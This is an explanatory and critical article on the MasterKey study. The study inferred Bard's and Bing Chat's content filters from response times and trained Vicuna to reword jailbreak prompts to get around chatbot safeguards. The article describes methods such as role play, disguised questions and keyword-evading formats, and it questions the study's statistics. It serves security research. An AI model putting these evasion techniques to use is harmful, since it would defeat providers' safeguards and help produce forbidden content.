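# MasterKey: the NTU study of automated jailbreak generation against LLM chatbots

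## Known jailbreak prompts tested on four chatbots in 2023

MasterKey is a computer-security study of ways to make commercial AI chatbots break their providers' rules. A team from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and several partner universities carried it out in 2023 on ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and, on a small scale, Baidu's Ernie. The team began with attack texts already circulating online. It then used response times to infer what hidden filters Bard and Bing Chat had, and trained a language model to write new attack texts, which by the team's count worked in 21.58% of queries.

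Each of these chatbots is a chat interface to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The provider publishes a policy listing forbidden uses and enforces it in two main ways. The first is safety training, in which the provider trains the model further, often using human ratings of its answers, until it tends to decline forbidden requests. (OpenAI has since moved away from training plain refusals. According to SC Media, it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, using "safe-completion", a method meant to make answers both safer and more helpful.) The second is a content filter, a separate component that checks prompts or answers and can block them. A user who gets a bare "I cannot help with that" usually can't tell which of the two produced it, and much of the MasterKey study deals with this problem.

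A jailbreak gets a chatbot to give an answer that its provider's usage policy forbids. A jailbreak prompt is a reusable text with a slot for the forbidden question. In *MASTERKEY*, the final version of the paper, Deng, Liu and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if the chatbot tries to answer the forbidden question. They did not check whether the answer was correct, so instructions full of errors count the same as instructions that would work. They had only black-box access to the chatbots, meaning that they could send prompts and see answers but could not inspect the model or its filters, so any conclusions they drew about the defences were inferred from the chatbots' responses.

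### Publication and disclosure

Five of the paper's nine authors were at NTU, including the two lead authors, doctoral students Gelei Deng and Yi Liu, and Professor Yang Liu, who led the study. The others were from the University of New South Wales, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Virginia Tech. The team posted a preprint on 16 July 2023 and revised it on 25 October. The preprint's public record is titled *MasterKey* (2023), but the abstract there still uses the tool's older name, "Jailbreaker", as does the title in the text of the October revision, *JAILBREAKER* (2023). The university announced the work in a news release on 28 December, and the team presented it in San Diego in early 2024 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference.

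According to the news release from NTU Singapore (2023), the researchers reported their findings to the providers as soon as they had successful attacks. Deng and colleagues say they were also working with the developers on testing and possible defences. They withheld the prompts their own model had written, at least until the providers had dealt with the problem, and did not release the training data containing their hand-made examples. But the paper includes one working prompt in full as a proof of concept, along with the templates for the training data, and the project's website lists the known prompts and the forbidden questions.

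None of the providers appears to have replied in public. Malay Mail and Tom's Hardware, in *Researchers train AI chatbots to 'jailbreak' rival chatbots*, mention the disclosure but quote no company. On his web page for the paper, Deng (2024) says the work helped strengthen security across the industry, but he names no specific change by a provider. His claim may well be true, but no public evidence links a fix in any of these chatbots to the team's report.

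### The earlier study of ChatGPT

MasterKey grew out of earlier work on ChatGPT alone by much the same group. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 jailbreak prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat up to 27 April 2023. Nearly all (97.44%) used some form of pretending, such as giving the chatbot a character to play. Fewer disguised the question as another kind of task or claimed to unlock a mode without restrictions, and these were often combined with pretending.

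The group then wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight categories that OpenAI's policy forbade. They put every question through every prompt five times on each of the two models behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. On GPT-4, the jailbreak prompts succeeded in 74.6% of attempts, against 29.0% when the group asked the same questions without them. Both figures are high because GPT-4 answered every time in two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak prompt. Without those two categories, the rates are about 66% and 5%.

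In the spring of 2023, a prompt that anyone could copy from a website would usually get past GPT-4's defences. It was unclear whether the same prompts worked on other companies' chatbots, and Deng and colleagues examined this question first.

### What the providers forbade and what they enforced

To compare the chatbots fairly, the team needed questions that all of them were supposed to refuse. They surveyed providers that had a detailed usage policy, a service open to the public and a model of their own. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Baidu qualified, though Microsoft's place on the list is questionable because Deng and colleagues cite a report in *The Verge* that Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The team started with the categories from the earlier study and added a new one whenever a provider's rule fitted none of them, which gave ten forbidden categories. They wrote five questions for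 each category and put them to the chatbots to see whether the rules held in practice.

All four providers forbade, and their chatbots in fact refused, questions in four categories:

- illegal activity
- harmful or abusive content
- violations of rights and privacy
- adult content

Outside these four categories, what the chatbots refused often differed from what their companies' policies prohibited. OpenAI's chatbots answered questions about political campaigning and high-risk government decision-making, although its policy prohibited both uses. Google and Microsoft did not enforce their rules against misleading content, and Microsoft also did not enforce its rule against "inappropriate" content. Ernie refused questions about political campaigning, although Baidu's policy had no rule against it. Only Baidu prohibited content harmful to national security and unity.

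Five questions per category provide weak evidence of how consistently providers enforce their rules, and the team reports only a tick or a cross for each provider, without the number of refusals. These limits matter little for choosing which categories to use in the later experiments. The survey found four in which an answer from any of the chatbots would break a rule that its provider both stated and enforced, and the team used only those.

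### The test of 85 known prompts

For the first experiment, Deng and colleagues gathered 85 jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat and the earlier study. Many addressed ChatGPT by name, so the team replaced it with the name of the chatbot being tested. They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat. They left out Ernie because it works best in Chinese, in which few jailbreak prompts existed, and because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts.

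The researchers combined five questions from each of the four shared categories with each of the 85 prompts and ran every combination ten times on each of the four chatbots, for a total of 68,000 queries (5 × 4 × 85 × 10 × 4). They then judged by hand whether each response broke the rule in question. They report no measure of agreement between reviewers.

| Chatbot | Adult | Harmful | Privacy | Illegal | Average | Successes |
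| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.53% | 14.29% | 24.88% | 21.76% | 21.12% | 1,436 |
| GPT-4 | 7.65% | 4.41% | 9.71% | 6.76% | 7.13% | 485 |
| Bard | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.65% | 0.53% | 0.40% | 27 |
| Bing Chat | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.76% | 0.88% | 0.63% | 43 |

The reported percentages do not match the stated size of the experiment. Ten rounds of five questions and 85 prompts make 4,250 attempts per chatbot in each category. Yet Deng and colleagues give 400 successes for GPT-3.5 in the adult category as 23.53%, which implies 1,700 attempts, and every other percentage in their results implies the same number. That would make 27,200 queries in all, equivalent to four rounds instead of ten. If the 68,000 queries and the counts of successes are both right, the true averages are much lower, at about 8.4% for GPT-3.5, 2.9% for GPT-4, 0.16% for Bard and 0.25% for Bing Chat. The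 October revision has the same discrepancy, which does not affect comparisons between chatbots because it applies to all of them equally. Either way, the prompts worked about fifty times as often on GPT-3.5 as on Bard, and about eleven times as often on GPT-4 as on Bing Chat.

The known prompts also did surprisingly badly on GPT-4. In the earlier study, jailbreak prompts had succeeded on GPT-4 in roughly 64% of attempts in these same four categories (45% for harmful content and about 70% for each of the other three). A few months later, prompts largely from the same source succeeded in 7.13% of attempts. OpenAI had probably blocked many of them by then. Liu and colleagues had already noticed the company blocking older prompts, and Deng and colleagues remark that many of the 85 no longer worked on newer versions. Differences in the questions, or in how each team accessed the models, may account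 for some of the drop. In the spring, GPT-4 had answered 7 of 100 questions in these categories without a jailbreak prompt. The later experiment reports no comparable rate for plain questions, so it is hard to say how much the known prompts still increased GPT-4's rate of answering.

### Extra filters, or prompts made for ChatGPT?

Known jailbreak prompts almost always failed on Bard and Bing Chat, and Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that these services had defences that ChatGPT lacked. They drew the same conclusion from how the chatbots refused. When a jailbreak failed on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the reply named the policy that the request had broken, and the chatbot would explain further if asked. Bard and Bing Chat said only that they could not help, and gave no explanation when the researchers asked which rule the request had broken.

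One would expect that behaviour if a component outside the model had cut off the answer and replaced it with a stock message, but a model whose safety training favoured short, uninformative refusals would look much the same. The MasterKey paper describes additional filtering at Bing Chat and Bard as something the researchers "discover" in one passage and "reasonably deduce" in another. In their conference slides, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) write more cautiously that the two services "may have" additional mechanisms and that they assume a content filter exists.

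Another explanation, which requires no hidden filter, is that people had written these prompts for ChatGPT and refined them on it by trial and error. Liu and colleagues had documented this process in one well-known family of prompts, where a version from late February 2023 succeeded 93 times and a version from early March succeeded in all 200 attempts. Prompts refined this way may depend on quirks of one company's model, and changing "ChatGPT" to "Bard" does not adapt them to another. Deng and colleagues worried that simply translating prompts for Ernie would spoil their subtlety and make them ineffective, and it is not obvious why swapping names should be safer.

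The prompts may have failed because people had written them for OpenAI's models, but this explanation is stronger for Bard, which ran on Google's own model, than for Bing Chat. If Bing Chat did run on GPT-4, the prompts still succeeded only about one-eleventh as often there as on OpenAI's version, so something Microsoft had added must account for most of the gap. It could have been a content filter, further training or standing instructions to the model, but the success rates alone are not enough to tell which. Deng and colleagues write at one point that Bard and Bing Chat "effectively block all the existing jailbreak attempts", but their results include 70 successes on the two chatbots together.

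A refusal looks the same whatever caused it, so more prompts of the same sort would not have shown the cause. The team therefore measured how long each chatbot took to refuse.

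## Inferring hidden filters from response time

Deng and colleagues noticed that the same chatbot took varying amounts of time to refuse. They guessed that it had begun writing an answer before something stopped it. If so, the length of the wait would show roughly when it was stopped.

MasterKey took the idea from time-based blind SQL injection, an established attack on websites. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a database command written in the language SQL. If the site doesn't check the text first, an attacker can slip in SQL of their own. The site may show no results or error messages, so the attacker uses a condition with a delay, such as "if the first character of the database's version number is 5, wait five seconds." The page looks the same either way, but a five-second wait means the condition is true. By testing enough conditions, the attacker can eventually read everything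 in the database.

The analogy is inexact because an SQL attacker chooses the delay and can make it long enough to stand out. The researchers could only ask the chatbot for answers of a certain length and hope that longer answers reliably took longer.

### Whether longer answers take longer

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so longer answers should take more time. To check this, the team took five ordinary questions from OpenAI's published examples and asked each chatbot for answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens. Between 50 and 200 tokens, the average time rose from 5.8 to 9.4 seconds on GPT-3.5, from 7.8 to 24.3 on GPT-4, from 3.3 to 8.5 on Bard and from 10.1 to 18.5 on Bing Chat. The correlation between length and time (1 is a perfect straight line, 0 is no linear relation) was 0.838 for GPT-4, 0.762 for Bard, 0.567 for GPT-3.5 and 0.465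 for Bing Chat.

Deng and colleagues call the correlation between answer length and response time strong for all four, but this overstates it for Bing Chat. The square of the correlation coefficient gives the share of the variation in time that length accounts for, which is 70% for GPT-4, 58% for Bard and only 22% for Bing Chat. Part of the reason is probably that Bing Chat searched the web before answering. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the service's safeguards last updated in April of that year, the system passed the top search results to the model along with the user's prompt. Searching would add a delay unrelated to the length of the answer.

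### The baseline and three tests

The team treated each service as a language model with a content filter. The filter might check the prompt, the answer as the model generated it, or only the finished answer, and it might look for particular words or analyze the meaning. They ran the timing tests on Bard and Bing Chat, where known jailbreak prompts had almost always failed.

For the baseline, the researchers put two harmless questions in one prompt and stated how long each answer should be, with the two totaling 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens. They then varied the prompt in three ways.

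In the question-last test, each prompt asked a harmless question, whose answer was as long as the two baseline answers combined, and then a forbidden one. A filter that read prompts would detect the forbidden question and cause a refusal almost immediately. If the filter read only answers, it would have nothing to block until the model had finished the harmless part, so the refusal should take about as long as the baseline. The team built 20 prompts for this test by combining five questions with four known jailbreak prompts.

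MasterKey reversed the order in the question-first test. With a filter that checked only the complete answer, the response would again take about the baseline time, while a filter that checked the text as it was generated would cut the answer off within moments.

In the flagged-word test, the team asked the chatbot for a harmless 200-token answer and told it to include a plainly forbidden word at a set position, such as the 50th token. If a filter checked each word against a list, it would stop the answer there, and the response should take as long as a harmless 50-token answer. The team assumed that a filter based on meaning might need extra time to process the sentence.

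The table gives the average times in seconds. In the last column, the number of tokens is the position of the flagged word.

| Chatbot | Tokens | Baseline | Question last | Question first | Flagged word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard | 50 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Bard | 100 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Bard | 150 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Bard | 200 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
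| Bing Chat | 50 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Bing Chat | 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Bing Chat | 150 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Bing Chat | 200 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 22.1 |

Bard took 10.5 seconds to write two harmless answers totalling 200 tokens. With the forbidden question last, it took 10.1 seconds, so nothing seems to have stopped it before it finished the harmless part. With the forbidden question first, it took 1.3 seconds, so it stopped almost at once. With a flagged word at token 200, it took 11.9 seconds, which is uninformative because stopping at the very end saves no time. Placing the flagged word at token 50 is a better test. Bard then took 3.7 seconds, close to the 3.4 seconds it needed for 50 harmless tokens and far from the 10.5 it needed for 200.

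Deng and colleagues concluded that both services checked the model's answers as it wrote them, not the user's prompts, and that they used both keyword matching and an analysis of meaning.

### The statistics

The team compared each test with the baseline using a z-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the individual timings. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two conditions took the same time. By convention, a difference is considered significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

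Putting the forbidden question first cut the response time by 56% to 88%, so that result hardly needs a statistical test. For their other two conclusions, the researchers had to show that the times did not differ from the baseline. They averaged the eight p-values in each test, got 0.34 for the question-last test and 0.07 for the flagged-word test, and read both as showing no significant difference.

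Averaging p-values in this way is not a valid test, because one large value can outweigh many small ones. In the flagged-word test, seven of the eight comparisons differ significantly from the baseline, six of them with p-values below 0.01. The exception is Bard at 150 tokens, whose p-value of 0.56 accounts for nearly all of the average. In the question-last test, three of the eight differ significantly. Even a high p-value would have meant only that the test detected no difference, which does not show that the times were equal. To show that they were equal for practical purposes, the team would have had to set in advance the largest difference it would treat as negligible, then show that the real difference was smaller.

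Three of the 16 z-scores in these two tests also have the wrong sign given the averages beside them, but correcting the signs would not change which differences are significant.

I would not throw out the conclusions for these reasons alone, 

because the size of the gaps matters more than whether they pass a threshold. The z-scores in the question-first test imply about 200 timings per condition, and with that many, a gap of around a second is enough to be significant. The largest gap in the question-last test is on Bing Chat at 50 tokens, where the refusal came three seconds *later* than the baseline. A filter that stopped the model on reading the prompt would have made it come much sooner. In the flagged-word test, the times rise with the position of the word, from 3.7 to 11.9 seconds on Bard and from 12.6 to 22.1 on Bing Chat, as the team predicted. A direct test of that trend would have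 been better evidence than eight comparisons with the baseline.

The flagged-word figures are ambiguous because the paper labels every row "token length". If that means the length of the requested answer here too, times near the baseline would show that nothing had cut the answers short. But the paper describes a prompt with a fixed 200 tokens and a movable flagged word, so the label more likely refers to the word's position here.

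### Keywords or meaning

None of the tests supports the claim that the filters analysed meaning. A filter that judged meaning as the text appeared would also stop the answer soon after a flagged word, so the flagged-word test could distinguish it from a word list only by the extra time it took. That extra time can be very short. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that judges answers sentence by sentence and takes 36 milliseconds per call on average. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various filter models. The individual timings in the flagged-word test had standard deviations of 2.2 to 6.2 seconds, which would hide the delay from all but the slowest of these filters, though filters in 2023 may have been slower.

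Bing Chat took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds longer than the baseline wherever the flagged word appeared. Under the team's assumption, this lag might point to an analysis of meaning, but they don't make that argument, and the extra instruction in the prompt could also have caused it.

### A filter, or the model itself

A short refusal by the model would also be fast. If a chatbot with safety training but no filter were given the harmless question first, it would answer it and then decline the forbidden one, taking about the baseline time. If the forbidden question came first, it might decline the whole prompt in one sentence. Deng and colleagues found this pattern in both tests. Judging by Bard's baseline times, 1.3 seconds is enough for fewer than ten tokens, about the length of "I cannot help with that".

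The result of the flagged-word test is harder to explain without a filter, since a model that avoids a certain word has no obvious reason to stop at the 50th token in particular.

The paper reports only response times. The researchers could have settled much of this by also reporting what appeared on the screen. If a finished harmless answer vanished and a stock refusal replaced it, something outside the model must have removed it, whereas if the answer stayed and a refusal followed, the model probably wrote both. They could also have checked whether the method gave correct results by running the same tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or on a freely available model with a filter of known design.

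### What Microsoft and Google had published

Microsoft's account confirms that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 and had content filters, which the MasterKey team had to infer, but it contradicts one of the team's main conclusions. Microsoft wrote that its classifiers, machine-learning models that sort text into categories, flagged harmful content in "search queries, chat prompts, or generated responses". It had designed additional prompt classifiers for features such as chat. Microsoft may have changed the system between April and the team's tests, but it seems unlikely to have removed a safeguard it had just advertised.

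The timing tests could have missed a prompt filter in at least two ways. The filter may have checked the mixed prompts and failed to flag them, which would look the same as having no prompt filter. Or it may have flagged them without stopping the model. Microsoft lists withholding generated content from the user as one response to a flag, so the model could have kept writing an answer that nobody would see. Deng and colleagues concede that their method fails if a service works like this, but they call the design wasteful and say that their later experiments ruled it out for both chatbots. The fast refusals in the question-first test are evidence against a service that always writes the whole answer before hiding it, provided that the refusals did not come from the model itself.

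The team also tried a prompt that mentioned an adult subject but asked only for a yes or no. Both chatbots answered, and the researchers took this as further evidence that neither checked prompts. The result is good evidence that neither used a crude list of banned words, but a classifier that judged meaning might reasonably have let the question through.

Google's 2023 overview of Bard described a system that drafted several answers and then checked them. In Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on*, the reviewer could open alternative drafts from a menu beside each reply, which fits this description. If Bard checked only finished drafts, it should have taken roughly the baseline time in the question-first test, but it took little more than a second. Either Google's overview left out a check that ran during writing, or the drafts were short refusals, in which case the timing reflected the model's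 safety training rather than a filter.

Deng and colleagues call their account of the defences a "valuable approximation" that may not match the real design, but they also state outright that Bard and Bing Chat "are not implementing input-filtering mechanisms". The response times make it fairly likely that something stopped answers partway through. They don't show that prompts went unchecked, and Bing Chat probably did check them.

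### The proof-of-concept prompt

The team used these findings to rewrite an existing ChatGPT jailbreak prompt, combining role play with an output format that a word list would miss. They report that the new version worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat. This is some evidence that the filters relied on matching words, and suggests that any analysis of meaning was not very effective. But the team gives no success rate for this prompt alone and did not test its parts separately, so the new format may not be why it worked.

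### Later timing research

Most later timing research on language models has examined what an outsider can learn about other people's conversations. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), for instance, treats response times as a threat to users' privacy. One study, like MasterKey, investigates how a provider's system works, and its statistics are much stronger than MasterKey's.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used response times to detect prompt caching. A provider that caches prompts stores its computations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. The team collected 250 timings of prompts that should benefit from a cache and 250 of random prompts, in random order, and tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. They required a p-value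 below one in a hundred million, and an even lower one when they ran several tests on one service. They found caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all users, which could reveal that someone else had recently sent a particular prompt. At least five providers made changes after the team reported the results.

Gu and colleagues also compared some of their results with the providers' documentation. For the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested, the timings showed a cache shared within each customer organisation but not beyond it, as both companies had stated. At DeepSeek the test detected no caching, although the company openly offered it and its own usage data confirmed that the cache was working. That failure is directly relevant to MasterKey's claim about prompt filters, because it shows that a mechanism can be present without detectably affecting response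 times.

Other researchers have since successfully used MasterKey's premise that response time tracks length. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, studied an eavesdropper who cannot read a user's encrypted messages but can measure the timing and length of the replies. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the eavesdropper could identify the language of a translation with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model. When GPT-4o sorted texts into categories and explained its choices, the eavesdropper could infer the category from the length of the explanation in about 75% of cases.

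The premise is weaker on services that use newer methods to generate text faster. In one, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used these timing differences to infer what people were asking ChatGPT and Claude. They found that the June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard questions, and suspect that OpenAI had not yet had time to add such methods. Anyone repeating the MasterKey tests on a service that uses them would have to separate the effect of a filter on response time from that of the subject matter.

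In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted data packets. They tested 28 models and estimate that, for 17 of them, an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. Packet sizes carried most of the information. Three defences, including random padding, reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

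By November 2026, researchers were also studying leaks between users of the same hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on one graphics processor and uses delays in shared memory to estimate the length of answers from a language model running on another. The attack worked in six of nine trials when the model could end its answers naturally.

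Tianwei Zhang of NTU, who co-wrote MasterKey, has since worked on a defence against attackers who try to recover other people's cached prompts. Such an attacker must try many continuations of the same opening. The system described in *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts these attempts and, once there are too many, delays its replies so that they look uncached. In the paper's tests, this reduced the success of three known attacks to nearly the level of guessing. The defence does not cover leaks through the number of tokens in an answer, which is the signal the MasterKey team used.

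## Training a model to write jailbreak prompts

Providers could block the team's proof-of-concept prompt as soon as they learned of it, so Deng and colleagues set out to train a model that would write many new jailbreak prompts. The model's narrow task was to reword a known jailbreak prompt without changing its meaning. Researchers call this text-style transfer, and a more familiar example is making a blunt email polite.

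The team trained a model instead of writing out rules for a good jailbreak prompt because nobody knew the rules. Their earlier study had found ten patterns, such as role play, but prompts that followed the same pattern could work or fail. A model might learn differences that the researchers couldn't put into words.

The drawback is that rewording a role-play prompt doesn't produce a new kind of attack. In the NTU Singapore news release, Deng says automated generation "can ensure comprehensive coverage" of possible misuse. Developers could certainly use such a model to try many variants of known attacks on their own chatbots, which is tedious by hand, but the model seems much less likely to find a kind of attack missing from its examples.

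### The three stages

The researchers started from Vicuna-13B, a free model that led a public ranking of open models at the time. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

The team first built a dataset from the 85 known prompts. They replaced names such as "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" with general terms, then asked ChatGPT to write variants of each prompt. A jailbreak prompt is a set of instructions, which ChatGPT might obey instead of rewording, so they marked off the text and told ChatGPT not to carry it out. They also added several ways of disguising the forbidden question from filters, and used their proof-of-concept prompt as a seed. The paper doesn't give the final size of the dataset.

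In the second stage, the researchers trained Vicuna further on this dataset to predict how a passage continues, as in its original training. They then trained it to reword prompts, using pairs of a known prompt and ChatGPT's new version of it.

A model that only imitates ChatGPT's rewordings will also imitate the ones that don't work. The third stage, reward-ranked fine-tuning, was meant to correct this. The team tried the rewordings on chatbots and gave them one point per successful jailbreak, so prompts that worked for many questions on several chatbots scored highest. They then trained the model on both good and bad rewordings. In their conference slides, Deng and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method normally uses people's ratings of answers, but here the score was the number of successful jailbreaks.

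The paper says the training ran on a server with eight A100 graphics processors, using the default settings of a public software package. It doesn't say how many queries the scoring took. That number matters to an attacker because a provider can notice and suspend an account that sends thousands of forbidden questions, as Baidu did.

### The evaluation

MasterKey wrote ten variants of each of 85 jailbreak prompts. The team used every variant to ask GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat 20 forbidden questions. For comparison, they did the same with variants written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the original Vicuna. That makes 272,000 queries (85 × 10 × 20 × 4 chatbots × 4 writing models). They also report repeating each experiment five times, which would bring the total to 1.36 million, so the stated figure of 272,000 presumably covers one round.

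The paper reports the query success rate, the share of queries that succeeded, for each chatbot and question category. The table below averages the rates across the four categories. Its columns show who wrote the prompts.

| Chatbot attacked | Known prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | MasterKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 32.7% | 2.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
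| Bard | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Average | 7.3% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |

MasterKey's headline success rate of 21.58% is an average across four models. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test and the easiest to jailbreak, accounts for about half of the total. Without it, the average falls to 14.2%.

MasterKey helped most on Bard and Bing Chat, which the average doesn't show. It multiplied the known prompts' success rate by 34 on Bard and by 22 on Bing Chat, where those prompts had almost never worked. On both OpenAI models it roughly doubled the rate. MasterKey's prompts succeeded nearly as often on Bing Chat as on GPT-4, although the known prompts had worked far better on GPT-4.

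The wording of the known prompts, which people had written for ChatGPT, was probably part of the reason they failed on Bard and Bing Chat, since GPT-4's rewordings raised the success rate on Bard from 0.4% to 2.1%. But most of MasterKey's gain came from something else, most likely the disguise that the researchers had worked out by hand and put into the training data. The researchers don't say whether they disguised the questions in the same way when they tested the other models' prompts. If they didn't, the comparison on Bard and Bing Chat is largely between disguised and undisguised questions, and is little help in judging the value of the training.

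A smaller doubt is that the team probably reused the first experiment's Bing Chat figures in the column for known prompts, since all four match to two decimal places. If so, any change Microsoft made to Bing Chat between the two experiments would affect the comparison.

### "Three times more effective"

The news release says that MasterKey's prompts were "three times more effective than prompts generated by LLMs". The paper's abstract instead reports a threefold gain over known prompts, most of them written by people (success rates of 21.58% against 7.33%). The gain is about 1.9-fold over GPT-4's rewordings and about 2.5-fold over GPT-3.5's.

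The release is correct if one averages the three comparison models, which gives 7.2%. But the original Vicuna lowers that average. Its rewordings did far worse than the prompts it started from, because it often failed to reword them. For example, when a prompt contained an instruction to print something, Vicuna printed the placeholder for the forbidden question. MasterKey's success rate was about sixteen times that of Vicuna, the model it was trained from, but part of this improvement came from learning to reword prompts, which GPT-4 could already do.

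### Two success rates that don't fit together

Deng and colleagues also report a prompt success rate of 26.05%, meaning that about 221 of the 850 generated prompts succeeded at least once.

If every prompt gets the same number of queries, the query success rate (21.58%) equals the prompt success rate (26.05%) multiplied by the average success rate of the prompts that worked at least once. Dividing 21.58 by 26.05 gives 0.83. So, averaged over the chatbots, about three quarters of the prompts never worked, and the rest worked on about 83% of their queries.

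The figures behind this pattern look wrong. The paper gives one further percentage for each chatbot: 38.2% for GPT-3.5, 42.3% for GPT-4, 11.2% for Bard and 12.5% for Bing Chat. It describes them in one place as the share of successes that came from the best prompts and in another as the share of top prompts that succeeded. Their average is exactly 26.05%, so they are almost certainly the prompt success rates.

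On GPT-3.5, 38.2% of the prompts worked at least once, yet 43.7% of the queries succeeded. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, because even if each of those prompts had worked every time, only 38.2% of the queries would have succeeded. The figures for Bard and Bing Chat have the same problem, and swapping the two OpenAI figures wouldn't solve it. Deng and colleagues had given the same numbers in the October revision. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the team calculated one of the rates differently from how they defined it, and the 83% figure is no more reliable than these numbers.

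The researchers concluded that a few very effective prompts produced most of the successes, especially on Bard and Bing Chat. This may be true, but they didn't publish how the successes were distributed across the prompts, which they would need to do to show it.

### Which parts of the training helped

The team ran an ablation study, removing one part of the system at a time to see how much it contributed. The full MasterKey did best, followed by a version without the reward stage and then a version without fine-tuning. The paper gives only this ranking in its text, with the averages in a chart, and calls the drop "significant" without reporting a statistical test. It also describes both reduced versions confusingly as "fine-tuned", including the one named for having no fine-tuning. The ranking is believable, since Vicuna clearly needed to learn the task, but the study didn't test what the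 hand-made disguises contributed.

Another weakness is that the paper describes no held-out prompts, meaning prompts reserved for testing. The team had found only 85 known prompts, and each writing model later received 85 to reword, so these were presumably the same ones. The paper also doesn't specify whether the questions or chatbots in the reward stage differed from those in the evaluation. Training may have rewarded MasterKey for rewordings that worked on the same chatbots used in the test, where it then produced similar ones. The other three models had no such feedback.

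How much this matters depends on the claim. For a provider, a prompt that works is a problem however the attacker arrived at it. But showing that the model learned something general about jailbreaking requires a test on unfamiliar prompts and chatbots. The news release goes further, saying that such a model can adapt and create new jailbreak prompts even after developers have fixed their chatbots. The paper reports no experiment in which MasterKey got around a developer's fix.

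The study came closest to testing an unfamiliar chatbot in a small trial on Baidu's Ernie, which the team probably couldn't have used for training because of the suspensions. They translated 20 of the generated prompts and 20 forbidden questions into Chinese and got a success rate of 6.45%. Trying every combination once would take 400 queries, but no whole number of successes out of 400 gives that rate. Five rounds, or 2,000 queries, would give it with 129 successes.

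Deng and colleagues say that the translated prompts "effectively compromise" Ernie, a strong claim given that the prompts failed more than nine times in ten. They don't report how often Ernie answered the same questions when asked plainly, or how well the known prompts worked on Ernie. They also don't say how they picked the 20 prompts. If they chose ones that had already worked elsewhere, a typical prompt would do worse. The trial shows that some of these prompts still work after translation, which the team had earlier doubted.

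### What counted as a success

All these rates depend on the team's loose definition of a jailbreak, which included any attempt to answer. The team judged the first experiment's responses by hand but doesn't say how it judged the 272,000 in this one. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken more than 750 hours.

The definition of success can make a large difference to the results. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of jailbreak and collected 900 responses from a small open model. A language model used as the reference grader sorted them into refusals, evasive answers, real compliance and gibberish. It classed 52.0% as something other than a refusal but only 16.9% as compliance. For 900 responses from a second model, the figures were 28.4% and 14.2%. The MasterKey criterion would probably give a count between non-refusals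 and compliance, because a reviewer checking for a broken rule would presumably not count gibberish or a polite change of subject as a success.

The gap between non-refusals and compliance was widest for a kind of attack that resembles MasterKey's. When the first model received encoded or otherwise obscured requests, the grader found that 99 of its 100 responses weren't refusals, but none complied. Small models often garble such requests, and GPT-4 would have coped better. But Deng and colleagues had the same problem with ciphers, which they dropped because of too many false results. If MasterKey's disguised questions sometimes led to confused answers, counting every non-refusal as a success would have inflated MasterKey's score more than those of the models it was competing with.

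In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the chatbot fully answered the original question. They labelled 330 responses from GPT-4o mini after removing those with phrases such as "I'm sorry". Only 73 of the 330 were successful, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. An automated judge from an earlier benchmark, which tends to accept any reply that sounds willing, found nearly all of these successes, but only 23.61% of the responses it passed were successful. These rates imply that it passed about 305 responses. When Huang and colleagues applied their standard to eleven published attacks, several scored far below the rates in the original papers, often because the attack had rewritten the question so much that the chatbot answered a different one.

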